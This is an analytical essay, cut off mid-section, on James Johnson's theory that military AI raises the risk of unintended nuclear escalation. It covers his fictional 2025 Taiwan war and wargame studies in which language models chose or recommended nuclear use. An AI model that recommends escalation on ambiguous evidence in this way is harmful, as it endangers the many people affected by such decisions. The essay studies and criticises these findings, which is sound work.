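# James Johnson's "AI and the Bomb" (2023): his forecasts of nuclear escalation and what has happened since

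## Johnson's theory of how AI could lead to unintended nuclear war

James Johnson is a scholar of strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen who works on how artificial intelligence may change the risk of nuclear war. He advises the US Department of Defense and NATO, according to the university. In *AI and the Bomb* (2023), he argues that military AI makes a conventional crisis between nuclear powers more likely to escalate into nuclear war without anyone intending it. He worries mainly about software that watches for attacks, sorts intelligence, steers conventional weapons and advises commanders, rather than machines that launch missiles on their own.

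Most of the book's ideas first appeared in Johnson's articles. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* (2020) describes the properties of AI that trouble him. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021) fits them to a theory of escalation that dates from the end of the Cold War, and *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021) revives an old worry about third parties. *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022) is a short version for a wider audience. It includes the "flash war" scenario, a fictional nuclear exchange between the United States and China over Taiwan, set in 2025.

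Johnson uses "AI" loosely. According to the review in Arms Control Today, *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), he applies it to a family of technologies that includes cyber tools, space systems, GPS and 3D printing. That makes his theory harder to test, because a crisis caused by a cheap drone or a hacked radar could count as evidence about AI even if it involved no machine learning.

### Unintended escalation and Kahn's ladder

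Johnson adopts the RAND Corporation's definition of escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because thresholds depend on the participants' judgment, two governments can disagree about whether anyone has crossed one, and much of Johnson's theory follows from that possibility.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side takes a step that it thinks is harmless but the other side thinks is serious, and the conflict grows. For example, NATO might reinforce the Baltic states to deter Russia, and Russia might read the troop movements as preparation for an attack. Accidental escalation comes from a malfunction, an error or an unauthorised act. In a piece for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Johnson recalls that during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962 the United States took seriously a false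 report of an imminent Soviet attack. If it had fired in response, the war would have begun by accident. In a catalytic nuclear war, a third party provokes two states into fighting each other, for example by hacking into one state's early-warning system and leaving a trail that points to the other. Johnson admits that the categories overlap. In the hacking case, the intruder and the victim both act deliberately, but neither nuclear power wanted the war.

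Johnson describes escalation using a ladder devised by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. It has 44 rungs of increasingly intense conflict, ending in "spasm or insensate war". Between groups of rungs, Kahn put firebreaks, which are psychological barriers that make leaders hesitate. The firebreak relevant here separates conventional from nuclear weapons.

Johnson thinks AI adds rungs and shortcuts to the escalation ladder. A new rung is an act whose seriousness states haven't agreed on. When China seized a US underwater drone in 2016, Washington called the seizure unlawful and Beijing called the drone a hazard to shipping. China returned it after some days of diplomacy, but no convention established how serious it is to seize an uncrewed vessel. A shortcut takes a conflict from a low rung to a high one, skipping those between. A cyberattack in a limited conventional campaign could do this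 if it disabled an enemy's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. The victim would then place the war on a higher rung than the attacker did.

### Posen's three causes of inadvertent escalation

Johnson draws on the political scientist Barry Posen to explain why states misjudge each other in this way. Posen attributed the danger to the security dilemma, the fog of war and offensive military doctrine in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991).

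The security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to defend itself make another feel less safe, and it responds in kind. The dilemma is worst when states cannot tell defensive equipment from offensive. AI is a bad case because software that helps a state protect its own missiles can look to a rival like a tool for a first strike. Beliefs about the technology also matter more than its performance. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often from outdated or inaccurate figures, so Beijing may be arming against capabilities that Washington does not have. He also cites the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider's paradox that a military that comes to depend on a resource, here digital information, gains power from it but also gives the enemy a reason to hit that resource first.

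Johnson expects AI to worsen the fog of war, the confusion that surrounds any fighting, though he grants that it could do the opposite. His reasons concern the people who read the output. Sensors produce more data than staffs can check (the US Navy has already reported being overwhelmed), and people under that load fall back on mental shortcuts and on what they already believe about the enemy. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Johnson's historical example, in the 2020 article, is VRYAN, a Soviet computer program meant to warn of an American first strike. Its input data were often biased, and its output heightened the Kremlin's fear that the United States was seeking first-strike superiority.

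Speed makes all this worse. Johnson compares a future crisis to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. Rival militaries have no regulator that can impose fail-safes on all of them, as a financial regulator can on traders.

Johnson also counts disinformation as part of the fog of war. False reports of a nuclear detonation, or of missiles leaving their garrison, could push a leader who follows social media into moves that the intelligence does not support. He cites the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, when false and doctored images spread after a terrorist attack in Kashmir, during an Indian election campaign, and fed calls for retaliation. The case shows that falsehoods circulate in nuclear crises, but it is much harder to say whether they changed what either government did. Johnson himself calls the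 effect of newer disinformation techniques in a nuclear crisis "empirically untested".

AI seems to add most to Posen's original account in the area of offensive doctrine. American and Russian doctrine both keep open the option of counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that support them. Mobile launchers and submarines survive by being hard to find. If AI can pick them out of a mass of sensor data, accurate conventional missiles might destroy them, and a disarming attack would no longer need nuclear warheads. The threatened state then comes under "use it or lose it" pressure to fire its weapons before they are destroyed. Johnson thinks the target's belief that such an attack would succeed matters more than whether it actually would. He also draws on prospect theory, a psychological theory which suggests that leaders run larger risks to avoid a loss than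 to make a gain, and a government that expects to lose its deterrent or its hold on power faces a very large loss.

There is some reason to doubt this last step. According to a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) summary of her chapter in a volume edited by the historian Hal Brands, Schneider draws on experiments and wargames, including her own, and finds that fear is far less likely to lead to pre-emption than anger or overconfidence. Johnson came close to the same view in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023), where he wrote that frightened people are generally more averse to risk than angry people. His earlier articles rely heavily on fear to explain why leaders would shoot first. If the psychology he later cited is right, fear alone would not be enough for "use it or lose it" pressure to make them do so.

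### An example: a strike on Chinese command systems

Johnson thinks that if the United States and China were fighting a conventional war over Taiwan, American commanders would have a strong incentive to strike early at the mobile missiles threatening their bases and ships, and at the networks that direct those missiles. Some of the missiles, such as the DF-26, can carry conventional or nuclear warheads, and the networks probably serve both conventional and nuclear forces. AI would help the attacker find launchers, guide weapons and perhaps break into the networks.

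Washington sees this as a conventional attack on conventional targets, but the systems Beijing has lost also carry orders to its nuclear forces. Chinese analysts already assume that the United States intends to use advanced conventional weapons to undermine China's comparatively small nuclear arsenal. Beijing has also prioritized not missing a real attack, even though a more sensitive warning system will presumably produce more false alarms. China's leaders must quickly decide whether a disarming strike has begun. If they disperse some nuclear launchers to show resolve, an American decision-support system (software that assesses a situation and recommends actions to human decision-makers) may classify the dispersal as preparation for a launch. Each government would then be responding to a threat that the other did not intend to make.

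Chinese and American assumptions about war make escalation harder to stop. In Johnson's reading, Chinese strategists trust that their country's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first will keep a conventional war from turning nuclear, so they give little thought to escalation by misunderstanding. They also doubt that a limited nuclear war would stay limited. American planners are apparently less worried about controlling a war after nuclear weapons are first used, and may underestimate how large a Chinese retaliation would be.

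Most of this chain would remain without AI. Johnson accepts this. He wrote in 2020 that AI on its own is unlikely to be a "strategic game-changer", and he expects it to reinforce the effects of existing weapons. In the example, AI makes the first strike more tempting and the fear more credible, and it leaves less time to think. An investigator would struggle afterwards to say how much of the escalation was due to AI.

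### The AI-security dilemma

Johnson calls the security dilemma, as worsened by AI, the "AI-security dilemma". The review in Arms Control Today describes three features of it. First, breakthroughs may come so fast that moving first looks safer than waiting to see what a rival has built. Second, the technology is ambiguous. A government may misread an ostensibly peaceful product, such as a satellite service whose data could have military uses, whereas in the older dilemma militaries misread each other's defensive weapons. Third, private firms build much of the technology for commercial reasons that no government controls, so states have to worry about companies as well as rival states. As an example, the reviewer cites Elon Musk, who changed the operation of his satellite internet service, Starlink, apparently in response to a Russian nuclear threat.

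The point about firms fits the United States better than China. Johnson describes Chinese "military-civil fusion" as a policy to co-opt or coerce companies into serving the armed forces, though he cites research indicating that forced technology transfers are probably not routine. The Chinese government would therefore have more trouble than the American government convincing others that it cannot promise what its companies will do next, which may be true in the American case.

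### Catalytic nuclear war

During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small nuclear power might deliberately provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. This never happened, and many came to think it unworkable. Johnson argued in 2021 that digital tools were making it easier for a third party to provoke such a war than to acquire a nuclear weapon or build a "dirty bomb".

His article for the Modern War Institute sketches three routes to unintended nuclear war. In the first, a non-state group hacks two rivals and makes each blame the other. In the second, someone floods open-source channels with fake satellite images of one state's nuclear launchers on the move. In the third, a state hires hackers to plant a deepfake in another country's AI-assisted intelligence system, and the deepfake shows a rival's generals plotting a first strike on that country. All three plots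 depend on the victim acting before it checks the information. Johnson says they could fail. For example, detection tools might expose the forgery, or the accused state might reassure the other through a back channel. He also concedes that attacking early-warning satellites and radars is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, though he expects AI to make such attacks easier.

Johnson gives a real example from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, and the Israeli defence ministry then called the report fictitious. The incident supports Johnson's premise, since a crude fake fooled a minister, but a public denial was enough to answer it, which supports people who doubt his conclusion.

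### The benefits he concedes

Johnson also sees benefits in AI. It could improve early warning and so prevent false alarms, above all in countries that lack advanced satellites and radars. China, for instance, might learn to tell a conventional missile from a nuclear one in flight. AI can find weaknesses in command networks before an enemy does. It can also search satellite images for signs of cheating on an arms control treaty, which would reduce the need for inspectors at sensitive sites. In 2022 Johnson added that AI might help nuclear forces survive an attack, and so ease the fear of losing them. He ended a seminar on the book on a hopeful note, according to *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence*, an account by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington.

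Johnson argued in 2020 that these benefits do not cancel the dangers, because better intelligence calms a rivalry only if both sides have equal access to it, trust its accuracy and mean each other no harm. He thought that improbable. That is a demanding standard, though. If one country can rule out a false alarm, both it and its rival are safer, even if the rival cannot do the same.

### Six claims to set against events

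Johnson never drew up a list of predictions, but six claims in his work are definite enough to compare with what has happened since.

- **(a)** AI will enter early warning, intelligence and conventional forces before it enters launch decisions. In July 2022 Johnson expected a material effect on warning and intelligence but not on nuclear command and control.
- **(b)** The consensus against delegating launch to machines is fragile. The word comes from the same July 2022 article. In September 2023 Johnson wrote that the consensus existed "for now, at least".
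- **(c)** AI will shorten decision time and narrow the room to de-escalate. He made this claim in 2020, repeated it in the October 2021 article and kept it in the 2023 book.
- **(d)** AI-made disinformation will worsen crises between nuclear states (the October 2021 article again).
- **(e)** Third parties will find it easier to provoke a nuclear war, as Johnson argued in the 2021 article on catalytic war.
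- **(f)** A "narrow window" exists for agreed limits, because states have not yet put AI into nuclear targeting, command and control, or launch systems. Johnson wrote this in October 2021.

None of the six claims has a probability or a deadline, which makes them much weaker as forecasts. Others can score the record of someone who makes many statements like "a 20 per cent chance by 2030", but not of someone who writes "likely" and "may". The problem is worst for claim (b), because a fragile consensus can last for fifty years without refuting Johnson, even though its collapse would vindicate him. For claim (c), the direction of the effect is uncertain. Johnson's 2022 article allows that AI could give commanders more time for informed decisions. In 2023 he reconciled this with (c) by saying that the tools may save a commander time while speeding up the war as a whole, which could be true, but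 somebody would have to measure it. Claims (a) and (f) are the easiest to check, because (a) predicts an order of events and (f) describes a window that can close.

Johnson acknowledged in September 2023 that his arguments were "mostly deductive" because evidence on nuclear escalation is so scarce.

### Reception and later work

A reviewer in Arms Control Today called *AI and the Bomb* the most important book on preventing nuclear war in recent years. He or she valued it as the first comprehensive attempt to work out what AI means for Cold War ideas of stability, and mostly extended Johnson's reasoning rather than testing it. Others have since taken up the same question, including Zatsepina (2026), who looks at Russia and at how different national understandings of deterrence could add to misperception once AI is involved.

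AI Frontiers' sceptical article *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on political decisions, and that nobody has data from nuclear wars with which to train a machine to fight one. Johnson could accept both points, since in his scenarios people make the decisions, based on information from AI systems.

The record of cyber operations is harder to reconcile with Johnson's theory. States have broken into one another's networks for decades, and this has rarely led to military escalation. It is not obvious why AI-assisted hacking would be different. His texts suggest one answer, that the record comes mostly from peacetime, while he is concerned with intrusions into nuclear command systems during a conventional war. He notes in the 2020 article that Chinese analysts regard even espionage against those systems as highly escalatory.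 The answer is reasonable, but that situation has hardly ever occurred, so the record can neither support nor refute his claim. He also acknowledged in 2020 that uncertainty about AI might make an adversary more cautious, which would be one explanation for the restraint so far.

Johnson extends the theory in later work. *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (2024) examines the idea that nuclear weapons deter all-out war but make smaller conflicts more likely, because each side trusts the other not to escalate that far. The University of Aberdeen's *Dr James Johnson revisits stability-instability paradox in newly published article* gives his example, the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops and militants into Indian-held territory, believing that its new nuclear weapons would restrain India. The dominant reading of the paradox is that such actions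 carry little risk of nuclear war. Johnson sides with a rival reading, that they always carry some risk, and argues that AI increases it. In *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, he considers generative AI that simulates an adversary's intentions and possible paths of escalation, producing a new kind of output that commanders may trust too much.

Johnson withdraws none of the six claims in the 2024 article, but he changes the background to two of them. He moves the flash war from 2025 to 2030, keeping the timetable the same to the minute, and assumes that both countries will by then have put AI-powered "autonomous strategic decision-making technology" into their NC3 networks. In 2021 he had argued that the window in (f) was open because nuclear command and control did not use AI, and in 2022 he doubted that AI would matter much there, which was half of (a). He presents the new date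 as part of an illustration and says that his scenarios are not predictions. He also says that the hypotheses in such scenarios should be falsifiable and go beyond "all other things being equal", but his hypothesis for the flash war contains the phrase "all things being equal".

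## The fictional 2025 war over Taiwan and the experiments that bear on it

Johnson's most detailed account of how AI could turn a crisis into a nuclear war is a piece of fiction. *AI and the Bomb* opens with one version of it, and he published another in the online magazine War on the Rocks in July 2022. In the magazine version, a computer recommends using nuclear weapons 85 minutes after a collision at sea.

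The plot depends on two decision-support systems. The American one, the Strategic Prediction & Recommendation System (SPRS), is a prototype for non-lethal work such as logistics, cyber operations and energy management. As tension over Taiwan grows, Washington puts it into service before testing is finished. China fears losing its advantage and fields a similar system, the Strategic & Intelligence Advisory System (SIAS). On 13 June 2025 Taiwan's president receives a delegation of American officials, and the crisis starts the next morning.

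| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:30 | A Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese reconnaissance vessel in Taiwan's waters and sinks it. |
| 06:50 | Bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations inflame the incident beyond what Beijing can contain. |
| 07:15 | Hackers attack American and Taiwanese military networks. Chinese anti-satellite weapons manoeuvre in orbit, and mobile nuclear launchers start to move. |
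| 07:20 | SPRS reports a major threat and recommends a show of force. |
| 07:25 | The White House authorises an autonomous strategic bomber to fly over the Taiwan Strait. |
| 07:35 | SIAS reports heavier traffic between American commanders in the Pacific and the Pentagon. |
| 07:40 | SIAS raises its estimate of the threat of a pre-emptive American strike. |
| 07:45 | SIAS recommends limited conventional strikes on American forces in the Pacific, including the air base on Guam. |
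| 07:50 | Chinese military leaders authorise the strikes. |
| 07:55 | SPRS warns Washington of the attack and recommends a limited nuclear strike. |

A limited nuclear exchange follows and kills millions of people before both governments agree to stop. Neither side uses fully autonomous weapons. The White House approves the bomber flight, Chinese military leaders approve the conventional strikes, and political leaders in both capitals authorise the nuclear exchange. Both governments could therefore have kept a pledge to maintain human control and still fought this war. Afterwards the designers of SPRS and SIAS cannot explain the systems' recommendations, and nobody has logs that could be used to reconstruct them.

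The end of the story is its weakest part. Johnson explains that the Chinese leaders strike because they have come to rely on SIAS and fear that the United States is about to disarm them. But on the American side, software built for logistics and energy management recommends a nuclear attack, and in the next sentence the exchange is over. A president would have other options at 07:55, including a conventional reply, and Johnson doesn't say why this one rejects them.

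### Scenery and mechanism

No such war took place in 2025, and some of the story's political background was already wrong when Johnson wrote it. In the story, Tsai Ing-wen wins a third term as Taiwan's president in 2024, but Taiwan's constitution allows only two consecutive terms and Tsai was already serving her second. Lai Ching-te ran for her party instead and won. The article dates the exchange to both 12 December and 14 June 2025. December is probably a mistake, since the book's version takes place in June, according to Arms Control Today.

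None of this is strong evidence against Johnson's theory. He called the story a "fictional counterfactual", and he could still be right about how a crisis would escalate even if he was wrong about an election. The story's value as evidence depends on whether each step would plausibly lead to the next. It requires software to recommend force on ambiguous evidence, people to accept the recommendation within minutes, and the other side to answer a show of force with more force. If those steps are realistic, they support claim (c), that AI will shorten decision time and leave less room to de-escalate.

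### Language models as national leaders

Johnson never says what kind of software SPRS and SIAS are. Most researchers who study what such a system might recommend have used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In an early test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models ran eight fictional nations for 14 turns. In each run, a single model controlled all eight nations and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. Nobody told it that the world was simulated. All five models in the study, GPT-4 and others of its generation, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Most did so even when the game began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long obsolete, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

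Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate test with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action from a 30-step version of Kahn's escalation ladder. The action did not have to match the intention. Nuclear-level orders also had a small chance of coming out one to three rungs higher than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

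At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and reached all-out war by accident.

No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession on the menu, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. These results appear to support Johnson's assumption that force leads to more force, but the game's rules also give a model that is trying to win good reason to escalate and hardly any reason to concede. Whichever side acts more forcefully gains territory, and enough territory wins the game. Some of the instructions also told the model that its opportunity might not come again.

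Payne also compared nine open-ended games with twelve that had a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and won none of them. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. Claude's usual peak barely changed. The deadlines limited the number of turns, but a model had as long to think about each move as before, so the GPT-5.2 result is not good evidence for claim (c). With a deadline, a side still losing on the last turn would lose for good, which resembles the "use it or lose it" pressure on the Chinese leaders at 07:50 more than a shortage of time. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the particular scenarios they came with.

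One of his scenarios closely resembles the flash war, because each side fears the other is about to strike first. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and it chose to de-escalate. In another, Gemini started an all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. *The Prompt War* (2025) makes the general objection that long games between models produce patterns of escalation too complex to trace to simple causes.

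Simpler experiments avoid that problem. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models single multiple-choice questions. The researchers come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. In 76 escalation scenarios, a model had to advise a nuclear-armed state, choosing from options that ranged from no escalation to nuclear use. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and the model that recommended nuclear use most often did so only 1.9 per cent of the time. For three of the eight models, the rate rose when the researchers told them that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

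Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. A system like SPRS might therefore recommend a nuclear strike at 07:55 and something milder if an officer ran it again.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that even the language of the prompt can matter. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When told to write out its reasoning in English, it launched in 93 per cent of the English runs. Five other models launched most of the time in every language. SPRS would presumably work in English and SIAS in Chinese, a language Touchent did not test. The launch rates can't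 be applied directly to the flash war, though, because launching always wins Touchent's game, whereas China can retaliate.

All three of the 2026 experiments tested GPT-5.2. The model launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every one of Touchent's conditions, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of Payne's open-ended games, and chose a nuclear option somewhere between 8 and 23 per cent of the time in Jensen and colleagues' experiment. Much of that spread presumably comes from differences in the rules, the wording and the available options. A military that built a real SPRS would have to make the same choices, perhaps without knowing how they affected the system's advice. It is therefore believable that such a system would sometimes recommend nuclear use, but these studies cannot establish how often. They also provide no evidence about decision time, since none of them tested a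 person under time pressure.

### People who take advice from machines

In the flash war, people have to act on what the software recommends. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a crisis much like Johnson's. An American carrier group meets a crowd of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait in 2026, and the teams recommend rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Whatever they recommend, the president then uses the weapon, which misfires and causes Chinese casualties. In the second round, the teams plan a response to China's reaction. Three older OpenAI models simulated teams of experts in separate games.

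Nobody in this experiment took advice from an AI, so it cannot show whether SIAS would sway a Chinese general. About 65 per cent of the human teams that had begun with de-escalatory moves took aggressive action in the second round. For the simulated teams the figure was between 73 and 86 per cent, but the margins of error are too wide to make much of the gap. Experts can evidently escalate after an accident without advice from an AI. Their choices also depended on whether China seemed to want a wider conflict, which suggests that a signal of restraint from Beijing could still have an effect. The accuracy of the AI weapon made no measurable difference to what they recommended.

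Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested the influence of machine advice directly by showing pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to say whether each plane belonged to their own military or the enemy's. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either finished extensive testing and training or was still going through it.

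Overall, people changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the suggestion came from an algorithm, those who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time, those who knew a little 25 per cent, and those who knew most 16 per cent. When the adviser was still in testing, people followed an algorithm more readily than a human analyst. That fits Johnson's story, in which both governments rely on systems they have not properly tested.

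People also changed their answers three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that time pressure makes people rely on machines, but it is weak, because the difficulty of a round depended on how much of the aircraft was hidden as well as on the time limit, and the effect was at least as large when the adviser was human.

Soldiers may be less likely than the public to follow an AI when it is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, cadets had roughly an 8 per cent chance of following it, compared with 18 per cent for the public. Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting correct advice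 in about 45 per cent of all the trials in the comparison. As a deadly example of this mistake, Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after dismissing their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

These results are evidence against the step at 07:50, when Chinese commanders accept the advice of SIAS within five minutes. If real officers resemble the cadets, they are more likely to distrust good advice than to accept bad advice. But Kahn and colleagues measured this only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's answer against a guide. The commanders in the story have nothing to check the advice against, and they cannot find out in five minutes whether a surge in American communications means an attack. Johnson is worried about this kind of situation.

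Nobody in any of these studies believed that a mistake would start a war, a limit that no better design would remove. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course for taking part. A real leader might be far more cautious or frightened than a player, and would have advisers to argue with and perhaps an adversary to telephone. Researchers also cannot calibrate their games against real decisions because, as Payne notes, no state has ever used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers.

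### Automated nuclear threats

Neither government in the flash war hands the launch decision to a machine, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe a reason a government might want to. In a survey experiment, they asked British MPs and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO countries with nuclear attack if they came to Estonia's aid. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

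A threat against a nuclear-armed state is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. Automation is meant to make the threat more believable by removing the leader's chance to back down. The Soviet Union built a partly similar system during the Cold War, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. If it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer. That system kept a person in the chain and was meant for retaliation, whereas the threat in the survey is meant to protect a conquest.

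This complicates Johnson's view that losing room to de-escalate can lead to war, because here a government gives up that room on purpose and may get its way without fighting. The comparison with Payne's models, which seldom de-escalated after a nuclear-level action, suggests that people may be easier to intimidate than software, although the two experiments are too different to prove it. If the threat works, Russia keeps what it has taken and there is no nuclear war, but if NATO intervenes anyway, nobody can stop the launch.

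The finding also gives some support to claim (b), that the consensus against delegating launch to machines is fragile, because it gives an aggressive government a motive to break that consensus. The motive may be weaker outside a survey. Schwartz and Horowitz's respondents read in the scenario that Russia had automated its threat. A real government would have to convince its enemy of that during a crisis, and any sign that its leaders could still switch the system off would undermine the threat.

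## Military AI and real crises since the book

In October 2021, Johnson wrote that states had not integrated AI into nuclear targeting, command and control, or launch systems. In July 2022, he assessed how AI would affect each nuclear function. He expected it to improve early warning, intelligence, missile guidance, missile defence and cyber operations. He thought it unlikely to matter much for nuclear command and control, where militaries had used automation for decades without letting it make the decisions.

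The public knows most about the United States, partly because its generals have to explain themselves to Congress when they ask for money.

### American nuclear forces

The clearest change is in cybersecurity. General Davis, who is in charge of the US Air Force's bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, told the Senate that his command was using machine learning to detect and defend against intrusions into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) networks (Davis 2026, *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*). He added that a human was "always in control" of the critical decisions, and nothing public suggests otherwise.

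Johnson's 2021 description therefore no longer quite fits the United States. The difference is small, because software that scans for intruders does not recommend firing, and Johnson listed this use among the benefits of AI. But if the software flagged a fault as an attack during a war, commanders might conclude that an enemy had started to dismantle their command system.

Davis also described an upgrade called the Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System, which merges several older planning systems into one real-time tool. He did not mention AI in connection with it, but a military could later add AI to this sort of software to make recommendations, as SPRS does in the flash war.

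Johnson expected more AI in early warning, but the public evidence there consists mostly of plans. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing American systems as semi-automated, with people interpreting the sensor data. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to help the US Space Force discard false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 a Pentagon office announced plans for a tool that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

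Missile defence is at a similar stage. Space Systems Command, part of the Space Force, wants AI integrated with tracking satellites and interceptors. In late 2025 and early 2026 it awarded 20 agreements to twelve companies for space-based interceptors, and it aims to demonstrate a capability by 2028.

According to Salem in *STRATCOM*, Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, told its annual symposium that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems. He listed these as parts of one large modernisation effort, so it is unclear how much of the AI will go into NC3. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

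### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began a large military campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Scharre and Depp call it the most notable case of AI supporting American intelligence analysis and planning. Agahi reports that the military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which made targeting much faster.

On the first day, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi cites it as a warning against relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The warning is fair, but it does not show whether or how AI was used to choose the target.

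Claim (c) is that AI will shorten decision time and leave less room to de-escalate. The war supports half of this, since it shows that AI can help an attacker find targets faster. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, so its leaders never had to decide whether to use them before losing them. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would presumably use the same methods to look for Chinese missile launchers, some of which carry nuclear weapons, and nobody knows how China would react.

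### China and Russia

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to integrate AI into their nuclear command-and-control systems as well as their conventional forces. He gives no evidence for the claim about nuclear systems. For the United States, that claim is hard to reconcile with Scharre and Depp's account, unless cybersecurity and plans for early warning count as a race.

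Open sources show more about what China's military wants than about what it has. In 2021, Johnson cited Chinese analysts who were optimistic about using AI in reconnaissance, drones and munitions to track and target an enemy's forces. In 2022, he pointed to the DF-ZF, a hypersonic glide vehicle that has some autonomous functions and can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Neither example shows whether China uses machine learning in early warning or nuclear planning today.

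China's nuclear buildup affects Johnson's theory, though it has nothing to do with AI. His example of a strike on Chinese command systems assumes that China has a comparatively small arsenal and fears losing it. According to Davis, China is on course for at least 1,000 operational warheads by the end of the decade, and its new missile fields will make its forces more likely to survive an attack. That should ease the pressure to "use it or lose it", although a larger force also gives Beijing more options for threatening others.

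Russia is even harder to judge. It is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo that would presumably have to steer itself for long distances, but it is not publicly known how much of the torpedo's guidance counts as AI.

On this evidence, claim (a) is right so far. AI is in use for intelligence and conventional operations, is on its way into early warning, and has no known role in launch decisions. This order was fairly easy to predict, though, since governments had little reason to start with the most dangerous use. AI Frontiers goes further than Johnson and argues that no government is likely ever to delegate launch decisions to machines, but that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war. Johnson was less accurate about the details, since machine learning appears to have reached the defence of American command networks before it reached the warning systems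 where he expected a larger effect.

Secrecy prevents a firmer conclusion, because a government could have used machine learning in its warning system or to choose nuclear targets without telling anyone. AI outside NC3 could also influence a nuclear decision, since a president facing a missile warning would read it alongside ordinary intelligence reports that AI may have helped to select.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

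The closest real test of Johnson's claims about crises is the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls it a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers and notes that it quickly escalated to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan.

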